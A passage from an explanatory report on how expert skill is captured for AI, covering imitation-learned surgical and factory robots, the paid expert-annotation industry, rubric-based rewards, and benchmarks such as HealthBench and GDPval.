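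Developers can use both records of decisions and experts' explanations. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on experts' written reasoning about creative work. The method deliberately leaves out reactions such as "this sentence doesn't read right", which come without reusable reasons, and the paper acknowledges that some knowledge is lost this way. But an editor who has that reaction usually changes the sentence, so a record of the edits would preserve what the explanation omits.

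None of the three studies tested whether the experts' decisions were good. Suppose Bridgewater's investors habitually skip reports about banks in small countries, and one of those banks later sets off a crisis. A model would still be marked right for skipping the report and wrong for flagging it. Raising agreement from 78 to 85 per cent could mean the model learned more of the investors' insight, more of their blind spots, or both. The same problem applies to research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of machine-written research proposals, has reviewers rate feasibility and expected success because an idea can look original and still fail in execution, but those ratings are also forecasts.

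Researchers could check some decisions against what happened next. They could take pitches from ten years ago and see whether the models' favourites produced findings that other scientists repeated. Bridgewater could check whether the documents its model selected came before large market movements more often than the ones it rejected. Old transcripts are not enough for tutoring, because the pupils never saw the experts' replies. Researchers would have to give the model's list to a randomly chosen half of a group of working tutors, and see whether their pupils got the next problem right more often than the other tutors' pupils.

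## Can the skill of a surgeon's or tradesworker's hands be recorded and copied?

Tutors, investors and journal editors work mostly in words, so a computer can easily store their decisions. Surgeons and plasterers work by moving, and somebody has to measure their movements before a machine can learn them. Dreyfus thought such skill depends on having a body like ours, while Collins expected machines to manage it in principle. Since 2025, robots trained on people's recorded movements have clipped and cut pig organs, removed the appendix from live rabbits and sorted parts on car production lines. These results favour Collins, but each robot learned a narrower part of the skill than headlines would suggest.

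### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut two tubes: the duct that drains it and the artery that supplies it with blood. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally steer from a console, to do this by itself. This stage of the operation has 17 steps. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each tube, cuts each tube, and moves back after every clip or cut.

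*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the two models that run the robot. Every three seconds, a planning model uses the last five endoscope pictures to produce a short instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. A movement model uses the instruction and the camera pictures to generate roughly the next two seconds of motion. The planning model also estimates whether something has gone wrong. If so, it replaces the instruction with a correction, such as to move the right arm to the right.

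Both models learned by imitation. The demonstrators recorded normal steps, but they also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the researchers also fine-tuned the planner on corrections in words, using a version of DAgger. They did this because small errors grow over a long task, and they thought teaching recovery was more realistic than preventing every mistake.

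The robot then completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders, which were outside the body and not in its training data. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. In one case the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and the planner steered it back to one. If the robot could not correct itself, it would probably have failed on most of the eight.

Eight successes are too few to establish a high success rate, because a robot that could manage only 69 per cent of organs would still get through eight in a row about one time in 20. The robot was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, although its movements were shorter and smoother. That comparison involved only one surgeon, and the robot and surgeon both used instruments that did not clip or cut, so that they could work on the same organs.

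### Whose hands the robot copied

Two research assistants with no clinical role operated the robot to record its training data, according to *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper that published the data. A surgeon in training had taught them how. By the paper's counts, one of the two recorded about 94 per cent of the 18,343 demonstrations. The Independent, however, reported that the robot had learned by watching surgeons at Johns Hopkins University.

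So the robot mostly copied one well-trained research assistant. If a non-surgeon can learn these movements well enough to teach them to a robot, this stage probably needs little of the feel that surgeons develop over a career. The result strongly suggests that a machine can learn precise movements from recordings, but it is only weak evidence that a machine can learn what separates a great surgeon from a competent beginner.

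The recordings came from 34 pig organs and last about 20 hours, though *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives slightly lower figures. To get more than 500 demonstrations from each organ, the assistants repeated every movement many times, using clips that did not lock and scissors they did not fully close. Hansen and colleagues then edited the cutting recordings so that the blades closed at a steady rate. The robot therefore learned where to put the scissors from a person, but learned how to close them mostly from the edited motion. The recordings contain no force measurements.

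People had also done the dissection beforehand, clearing away tissue until both tubes were in plain view. They left out about a tenth of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, but surgeons have to operate on patients like that too. During the tests, people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The robot coped with red dye that imitated blood, which was not part of its training, but real bleeding also has to be stopped, and a living patient's organs move with every breath.

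### Sensors on a surgeon's own instruments

The appendix study by Yee and colleagues went further by taking its demonstrations from surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments and by having the robot operate on live animals.

A rigid instrument that enters the body through a fixed port can swing up and down or sideways, twist, and slide in or out, and its jaws can open and close. The researchers clipped a small device to the part of the shaft that stays outside the body. A motion sensor in the device measured the instrument's angle and twist, a light-based sensor measured how far it had gone in, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measured how wide the jaws were open. The researchers also recorded the use of the foot pedal that switches on the current for burning through tissue.

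These signals reach the computer with different delays. In the first version of the device, the angle arrived about 25 milliseconds late and the depth about 350 milliseconds late, so the raw record paired the instrument's angle with its depth from about a third of a second earlier. To measure the delays, the researchers had a robot arm move the instrument along a known path. They shifted each signal back by its delay, which cut the depth error during movement from 2.7 to 1.4 millimetres.

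The correction made a large difference. In a simulator, a policy trained on the corrected recordings safely lifted the appendix in 13 of 16 attempts, while the same policy trained on the uncorrected recordings did so in three. Yet the uncorrected version was slightly better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements. The researchers also compared five versions of the policy that differed in how much of the vision network they had retrained. As the predictions became more accurate, the share of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its port rose from 6 to 69 per cent. Agreement with an expert was a doubtful measure of success for investors and editors, and in these tests closer agreement went with worse performance.

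The researchers also deliberately left the jaws' opening width out of the policy's inputs. When it was included, the policy learned that closed jaws usually stay closed, and kept closing them. More information about the expert's situation does not always help a learner, because some of it results from what the expert has just done.

For the final version, the researchers recorded operations on four live rabbits in a single session and kept 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes. Nearly all were rehearsals, in which the surgeon pressed the pedal with the current off. Only the last recording in each animal could show the appendix being burned through, so the robot had at most four examples of a real cut. Adding recordings from dead rabbits made the predictions more accurate when the researchers used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when they used half or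 all of them.

The robot then operated on four other live rabbits, with a surgeon placing the instruments and handing over control each time. In three rabbits, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and burned through the appendix. This took 15 to 34 seconds, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth, a safety system stopped one arm before the learned policy had done anything, because the arm's joints were in an awkward position at the handover. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

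### Knowing where you are in the operation

The surgeon's only job while the robot worked was to press a key to indicate which phase the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. The robot needed this because its policy uses only the last fifth of a second of input, and two instruments near an appendix look much the same before and after a failed grasp.

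Yee and colleagues trained a model to work out the phase from the video. On the live rabbits it agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6 per cent of steps, about the same as guessing at random among four phases. They attributed this to distribution shift, because the endoscope images during use differed from those in the training recordings. Wrong phases also made lifts less safe in the simulator, where a predictor trained on demonstration video reduced the number of safe lifts from 13 to 5 out of 16.

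The robot learned how to move two instruments together within a phase, and when to turn on the current once told that it was time to cut. It did not learn to judge when one phase was finished and the next could begin. It also could not learn how hard to pull from direct measurement, because the device does not record force. It could learn only how far the surgeon pulled and what the tissue looked like at the time.

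Machines can probably learn to track the phase of an operation. The gallbladder robot's planner predicted the right next step 97 per cent of the time, though on organs that people had prepared and positioned like the training organs. A surgeon working in a different hospital with a different camera can still tell whether the appendix has been lifted.

### Learning from surgical film

Sensors help only with future operations, but surgeons have already filmed a great many. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train robots on these existing videos in *SurgVIL*. Their software fits a three-dimensional model of the instrument to each frame to estimate its position, then calculates approximate movements from the changes between frames. They combined these videos with an equal number of accurate recordings of people operating the robot on plastic practice models.

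The robots had two separate tasks: picking up a needle and cutting one of the clipped tubes of a gallbladder. The table shows how often each of three learning systems succeeded in 20 attempts on real pig tissue.

| | Needle, practice recordings only | Needle, with film | Cutting, practice recordings only | Cutting, with film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained from scratch | 1 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| π0, pretrained on general robot tasks | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
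| GR00T-H, pretrained on surgical robots | 8 | 10 | 4 | 11 |

More practice on plastic did not have the same effect as the film. With 1,000 practice recordings of the needle task and no film, the first system succeeded 19 times out of 20 on the plastic pad but never on pig liver. When the researchers kept the film but set all its estimated movements to zero, the system succeeded only twice. So the robot learned something about movement from the film, as well as what flesh looks like, even though the estimated positions were wrong by an average of 6.3 millimetres for the needle instrument and 9.5 for the scissors.

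Those errors seem hard to reconcile with the rabbit study, where a depth error of 2.7 millimetres ruined the lift. The most likely explanation is that the robot learned the fine movements from the accurate practice recordings and roughly where to go on real tissue from the film, so film alone might not have been enough.

The cutting results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the video for that task came from ImitateCholec, the laboratory recordings of pig gallbladders used to train the earlier robot. Only the needle task used video from outside sources, including prostate operations. Even the best version for that task, which was also given the needle's starting position, succeeded in only 14 of 20 attempts on pig liver and 9 of 20 on chicken breast with fake blood.

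Video from an endoscope doesn't show force or anything hidden behind an instrument. It also loses depth, though some of that may be recoverable because many surgical endoscopes take two pictures side by side, as a pair of eyes does. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) uses these paired images instead of the extra cameras that other researchers mount on the robot's wrists. Good measurements would still be preferable to estimates, but even a robot's own readings can be poor. *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, an earlier project, found the da Vinci robot's joint measurements so imprecise that policies trained directly on them often failed. The researchers instead had the robot learn relative movements, meaning how far to move from its current position.

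The da Vinci robots, with which surgeons did about 3.15 million operations in 2025, are a much larger source of movement data, but researchers mostly cannot use it. Chen and colleagues write that regulations and the robots' manufacturers often restrict the collection of this data in hospitals. In Collins's terms, this part of a surgeon's skill is closer to a trade secret than to knowledge that is tacit because of how the body works.

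### Depth, tension and touch

A surgeon sewing up a wound has both hands full, so an assistant grasps the loose thread after each stitch and keeps it gently taut. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught this job to a cheap robot arm using 160 demonstrations, which took less than an hour of recordings. In tests on a silicone pad, with a person holding the thread still, four learning systems grasped it 50 to 75 per cent of the time.

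Most failures were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. More demonstrations made the arm less likely to drift off course or get stuck, but the depth errors remained, as one would expect if the recordings lacked a necessary cue. The researchers suspect that the camera images don't show the distance to a thin, pale thread clearly enough. Removing the side camera made the depth errors worse, so a better view might reduce them.

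In a trial with a surgeon who was sewing, the best system completed 92 per cent of stitches. The surgeon may have made this easier by offering the thread where the gripper could reach it, just as people using a bread machine make up for what it lacks. In the tests on the pad, the robot was scored only on whether it caught the thread, not on how gently it pulled, which is the part of an assistant's job that depends on feel.

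Some surgical instruments can measure force. In September 2026, the maker of the da Vinci robot announced European clearance for force feedback on its latest model, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. The feature lets surgeons feel some of the resistance that they couldn't feel with earlier robots. The instrument has to measure this resistance to reproduce it for the surgeon, so a future training set could include those measurements.

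Outside surgery, Wenhai Liu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a hand-held peeler that records both its movement and the force on the vegetable. A robot that learned from both succeeded about one and a half times as often as one that learned from pictures alone. Peeling a courgette is a simple skill, but as in many skilled trades, the hand presses harder or softer to make up for what the eye gets slightly wrong.

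### Factories, kitchens and building sites

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera pictures and instructions into a robot's movements. *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026) describes it as an attempt to get robots to handle everyday tools and delicate, flexible objects. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot from Apptronik took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. As with the gallbladder robot, one model kept track of the job and another moved the arms and hands.

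*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. These details matter because, if the 96 per cent refers to single brackets and the robot picks one a minute, somebody has to sort out a failure about every 25 minutes. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive says that the model improved markedly after only a few weeks of extra training and did only slightly worse on the real line than before it was moved there.

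Picking a bracket out of a jumbled bin used to be a standard example of something people do easily but cannot explain, and robots can now do it on a working production line. But most people could learn this job in a day, so it is hardly a craft. The laboratory tests came closer to skilled handwork, with more than 200 tasks that included serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Google DeepMind reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier model's. These relative gains alone don't show how reliable the robot is, because going from two successful bows in ten to four is also a 100 per cent improvement.

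Part of manual skill is knowing when to stop, as a cook must. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that identifies the moment to stop in video, for example when a cup of coffee is full. It was right 91.3 per cent of the time, and its estimates were off by just under a second on average. An error of that size hardly matters when pouring coffee slowly, but it can matter a great deal when making caramel.

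Dreyfus's worry about bodies also looks weaker now. Google DeepMind (2025) found that Apptronik's humanoid could do tasks taught only to a two-armed laboratory robot, and vice versa. This suggests that such skills do not depend heavily on one particular body, though both robots had cameras and grippers or hands.

The cheapest way to record handwork is to film it from the worker's own head. Simar Kareer and colleagues at Georgia Tech had people wear camera glasses while they did chores such as folding clothes and packing groceries, then trained a robot on this film and ordinary robot demonstrations. An extra hour of film of human hands improved the robot more than an extra hour of robot demonstrations. If the same is true of skilled trades, a plumber wearing the glasses could produce training data during a normal day's work. But the glasses do not record how tight the joint felt, and the plumber's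 hand often covers the spot where the tool meets the pipe.

In some trades, employers have avoided the need to copy hand skills by simplifying the work, which is Autor's first workaround. Carmakers have used welding robots for about half a century, mostly to repeat a programmed path on parts that clamps hold in the same place each time. Some building firms finish plasterboard with a machine that sprays on the filler and sands it flat, so nobody has to copy the plasterer's trowel stroke. We can't infer from these machines whether one could learn to weld a rusty gate or patch an old wall.

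### Has any manual skill resisted?

Almost none of this is routine yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, reports that most surgical robots on the market still have no autonomy. Some demonstrations also sound more autonomous than they were. In July 2026, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) described humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from pigs, but surgeons guided them. Machines have progressed further in supporting tasks. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout whole operations in live trials, based partly on what surgeons pay attention to at each stage. It gave a better view than human assistants did.

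Researchers can now record what the worker sees, how a tool turns, when its jaws close and where it is, usually to within a few millimetres. They can also record force, but none of the surgical robots described above learned from force measurements. Heat, weight, vibration and texture are mostly missing from the data too. Many skills depend mainly on these cues, including O'Connor's glassblowing and finding the membrane for an emergency airway.

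No machine in these projects failed to learn a skill when it had a good record of the relevant cues. Most of the errors that persisted had an identifiable cause in the record, such as a thread whose distance the cameras could not show or an endoscope unlike the one used in training. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that machines can't learn manual skills because they are bodily. But we can't tell whether a machine could learn glassblowing or how to feel for a membrane until somebody records the weight and touch involved and trains a machine on them. The surgical projects also covered only short stages with a clear end, and a person prepared the tissue or placed the instruments first. These may be the easiest parts of a surgeon's work to copy, because the difficult decisions are already over.

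## How AI developers collect professional knowledge

A research assistant could teach the gallbladder robot, but developers usually have to pay doctors and lawyers to teach a model to diagnose illness or advise on a merger. Suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake recruit these professionals and organise their work.

The industry began with the much simpler task of labelling pictures. Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* quotes Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the supplier Invisible Technologies, describing that work as "cat/dog, cat/dog, cat/dog". Workers later wrote and rated replies for chatbots. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), developers then began to worry that chatbots trained on such ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to see whether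 it works, and a model can learn from many such trials. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work in their fields.

One Mercor contractor, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

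### Answers, rankings, corrections and reasons

In the most direct form of expert annotation, the expert writes an answer for the model to imitate. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works for Mercor, told Fast Company Middle East that she gives models cases that puzzled her in practice, looks for where they fail, and writes a better response. The developer then fine-tunes the model to predict such responses word by word. An answer can contain judgement that its author could not state as a rule, such as which of six possible diagnoses to mention first and how firmly. But the model is trained only on the finished text, so it gets no information about the possibilities the doctor considered and dropped, or about how the patient looked unless someone described that in the question.

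Experts can also rank two or more answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their rankings and then scores the answers of the model being trained. Ranking suits judgement that people can't explain, like that of Bridgewater's investors. But each comparison contains little information, because it doesn't identify which sentence made one answer better. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models also need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

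A correction is more specific. The expert edits the model's draft, and the difference between the two versions shows what the expert objected to, even if they never say why. As with DAgger, the expert spends time on mistakes the model actually makes. But this works only while the expert can improve the draft. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models were scoring higher than physicians without such help, at least on OpenAI's own test.

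Experts may also write out the reasoning that leads to an answer, or mark each step of a model's reasoning as right or wrong. The model can then learn where an argument went wrong, not just that the conclusion was wrong. Gunjal and colleagues note that this guidance is detailed but expensive. It works well for collecting relational tacit knowledge, which experts could state but normally don't. It is less reliable for automatic skill, because experts may describe reasoning they do not use, as the flight instructors would have done if asked how they scanned their instruments.

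### A rubric worked through

Experts usually write a separate rubric for each task. Another language model, called the judge, checks answers against the rubric. The following example is invented.

A homeowner files an insurance claim for a kitchen floor ruined by water. The policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones. The homeowner says a pipe burst the day before, but the photographs show black mould under the sink. The model has to write a recommendation for the insurer.

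| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the exclusion for gradual leaks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Points out that the mould suggests a leak lasting weeks | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends inspecting the pipe before deciding | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives reasons that the homeowner could understand | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuses the homeowner of lying without proof | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | | 9 | 6 |

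Dividing each total by the 14 points available gives a reward of 0.64 for answer A and 0.43 for answer B. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that score above the average for the task. The average here is 0.54, so training favours answers like A, although only B mentioned the mould, which the expert valued most. Developers reduce this problem by sampling more answers per question. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. If one of these mentioned the mould without the accusation and also met the criteria about the exclusion and the inspection, it would score at least 12 points, more than either A or B.

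The size of the penalty can change which answer wins. If the expert had set it at 3 points, both answers would have scored 9, and training could not have distinguished them. At 2 points, B would have won. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise simple addition partly because very different answers can earn the same reward. Their method estimates an answer's overall quality from the pattern of criteria it meets, and models trained with it scored 1.7 points higher on average than those trained with a standard method.

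Other developers treat penalties separately. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a paper from Surge AI, use this reward:

r = q + αb − βp

Here q is the share of required criteria the answer meets, b is the share of bonus criteria it meets, and p is the share of prohibitions it breaks. The developer chooses α and β to set how much bonuses and penalties count.

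An assessor who feels that the photographs look wrong cannot write the second criterion until she realises that the mould caused the feeling. A rubric therefore cannot convey knowledge that its author remains unable to put into words. But the author looks at one case at a time, and doing so helped PUFF's lung specialist state rules that he had never written down. By assigning points, an expert can also show how much something matters without explaining why.

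The procedure at Surge AI resembles the way PUFF was built in other ways. Authors first read several models' answers and restate in their own words what the user wants. They mark a sample answer by hand and check that the judge agrees. They then edit the answer so that the verdict should change, and check that it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The author had to specify that alliteration means repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables, a rule most readers of poetry know without ever having said it.

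### Simulated workplaces and real documents

A rubric for a single answer cannot teach a model how to work in an office, so developers also pay for simulated workplaces. In these, a model uses software, searches files and completes tasks that a program or a judge then checks. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support company with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records, such as orders and customers. In one task, a search for the brand "Vortex Labs" finds nothing because the company's system stores the name without a space. Weaker models accept the empty result, while better ones try another spelling.

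A new employee would learn the system's quirks by using it, and a model can learn them the same way, without an expert having to state them. However, it can learn only the quirks that the designers put in. Developers also need experts to write realistic tasks and decide what counts as success. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which a model works with electronic health records on 100 cases from 21 medical specialties. The benchmark has 670 checkpoints. A program can verify some of them by checking what the model changed in the record. Others, such as whether the reasoning was sound, require a rubric.

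Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (2026) consists of 480 tasks that bankers, management consultants and lawyers created across 33 simulated projects. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival test based on a survey of 322 experts, criticises the banking tasks in *APEX-Agents* as too small. They took people only 1.36 hours each on average, just 17 per cent required the model to produce a file, and graders typically had fewer than three criteria to check.

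Developers also want work that professionals did before anyone thought of using it for AI. OpenAI and Handshake have asked contractors for material from their past and current jobs, according to documents that Wired obtained in January 2026. Hills's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* explains that contractors supply the original request from a manager or client and the file they produced in response, and it describes the purpose as testing AI agents. Outlook Business's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* also mentions training. OpenAI gave contractors a tool for removing confidential details.

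These pairs of request and result are behavioural records like those used in imitation learning. They may preserve decisions that a consultant would not think to put in a rubric, such as leaving a slide out because of who would be in the room. But a model may be unable to learn why the slide is missing, because nobody recorded the phone call where the client explained the office politics. Removing confidential details from the records can remove more of the reasons.

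### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. The company had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, covering accuracy, communication and awareness of context, among other things. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has positive or negative points. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 are shared across conversations, and OpenAI used these to measure how much physicians agree.

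*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians about whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. They marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, and two graders guessing at that rate would have disagreed in about 35 per cent of cases.

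Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts. They mostly agreed on very good and very bad answers and split on the ones in between. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving physicians fuller cases might therefore reduce their disagreement.

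GPT-4.1, the automated judge, scored 0.709 out of 1 for agreement with the physicians, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. The judge agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, which was 55 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports an average of 0.826 for its own judge against two groups of physicians on a Chinese medical benchmark, though the criteria were different.

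In 2026 OpenAI followed HealthBench with *HealthBench Professional*, which has 525 cases of the kind clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work. At least three physicians wrote and settled each rubric over three rounds. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers test medical AI, compared the rubrics' criteria with published guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 were supported by a guideline, 67 were absent from the guideline consulted and 28 contradicted it. A language model did most of the matching, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3 per cent.

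So OpenAI mostly paid physicians to restate explicit knowledge. Their choice of points may still reflect unwritten expertise, because a guideline covers many patients and a physician has to decide what matters for a particular patient. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians weighted its criteria without giving reasons. This makes the weights hard to check, but it is also what we would expect if the physicians were using judgement they couldn't fully explain.

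### GDPval

OpenAI asked professionals, including nurses, lawyers, engineers and estate agents, for tasks based on their own work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine largest sectors of the American economy and chose occupations that pay the most in total wages and that people do mainly on a computer.

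OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Applicants needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The accepted experts had 14 years of experience on average, and at least five worked on each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work, which takes a professional about a working day on average. Other people reviewed every task at least three times.

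For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared finished work from models and professionals without being told which was which. Comparisons took over an hour. Pairs of experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time. It did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because language models tend to favour their own answers.

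OpenAI excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, as well as manual work and tasks that require talking to other people. Reviewers also had to confirm that another member of the occupation could do the task with the information provided. The request therefore had to include whatever the original professional knew about the client or the office. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on requests cut to 42 per cent of their original length on average, without details such as where to find figures and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled to work out the context. Nobody tested whether a professional from another firm would also have struggled.

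### Training on rubric scores

HealthBench and GDPval are tests, but developers can use the same kind of material for training. Gunjal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI, trained a small model called Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared several ways of using expert knowledge:

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
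| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitation scored lowest, but the comparison favoured rubrics because physicians' rubrics also determined the test scores. Training on rubrics in effect taught a model the marking scheme. The surgical trainees who learned from interviews had a similar advantage, because their checklist was based on the same interviews.

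Surprisingly, rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. In one example from a related dataset, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic and a standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. A model turned this into a rubric with five points for the formula and five for the smaller dose. It could write the second criterion without an expert because the reference answer already included the caution. Seeing reference answers added 3.9 points for model-written rubrics and 7.8 points for marks out of ten. This suggests that the expert's answer matters more than who breaks it into criteria.

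Mehta, Panavas and colleagues trained another small model on about 900 tasks with rubrics written by experts. On new tasks, the share of rubric criteria it met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent, almost matching a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. Its scores also rose on two outside tests, from 28.2 to 36.6 per cent and from 41.1 to 51.2 per cent. But the researchers reported only one training run, and the tasks were mostly business writing and scheduling with many instructions to follow. The model probably got better at keeping track of requirements, a useful skill but a different one from a senior lawyer's judgement.

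*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a similar experiment, from 0.756 to 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its researchers chose the best version of the model using the same questions they used to score it, which inflates the result. In the simulated support company, the share of unfamiliar tasks that a much larger model completed rose from 25.4 per cent to 36.8 per cent.

Leading developers disclose little about how much expert annotation improves their models. Many suppliers keep their clients' names confidential, and Katya's managers referred only to "the client". The most detailed published evidence comes from Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell this kind of data and mostly tested it on small models. This is good evidence that rubrics can work as training rewards, but it doesn't show how much of the best models' progress is due to them.

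### Workers, pay and selection

In late 2025 Mercor told Fast Company Middle East that it had more than 30,000 experts and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per expert, so most must do it as a side job or in short bursts. Fitzpatrick said a client might ask his company to find 50 computational biology specialists overnight and expect usable data within a week.

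On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that some recruiters offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. These are all advertised rates, and a project may last only a few days.

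Some professions are better represented than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 tests of AI and found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five test questions. It counted five of seven legal occupations as covered, but only 12 of 89 in the group that includes doctors, nurses and therapists. The map describes public tests, and developers may have private data for other jobs.

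Suppliers also select people for their ability to explain. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), an earlier test of professional work, Mercor interviewed experts for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the best to take a test in writing questions and rubrics. Mercor began with 76 experts and later had 137. This is a sensible way to get clear rubrics, but it may exclude a brilliant negotiator who can't explain how she does it. To learn from her, a developer would need recordings of her negotiations.

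## Does putting expertise into rubrics and labels distort it?

Even an expert who explains herself fluently may pass on a distorted version of what she knows. Describing a skill might interfere with it, and the reasons she gives might have played no part in her decision. A rubric might keep only what is easy to state. Averaging her judgements with those of other experts may produce a standard that none of them holds. Psychologists have studied how people describe skills and explain decisions for decades, mostly outside AI training. The evidence on rubrics and averaging is newer and comes largely from AI development.

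### Describing a skill can disturb it

In 1990, psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25 per cent worse at picking him out of a line-up. The psychologists called this verbal overshadowing and suggested that a description gets in the way of details that are hard to put into words.

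Describing someone does make people less likely to identify him later, but the size of the effect depends on timing. For the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), researchers at several centres ran two versions of an experiment in which people watched a video of a robber and later tried to identify him in a line-up. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4 per cent less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. Those who spent 20 minutes on something else before describing him were 16 per cent less likely to. The versions differed only in the order of the tasks, so the later description came both longer after the video and closer to the line-up. Either change could explain the larger effect.

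Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found a similar effect on preferences. They had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the students' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Among students who had to write down their reasons before rating, the correlation was only 0.11.

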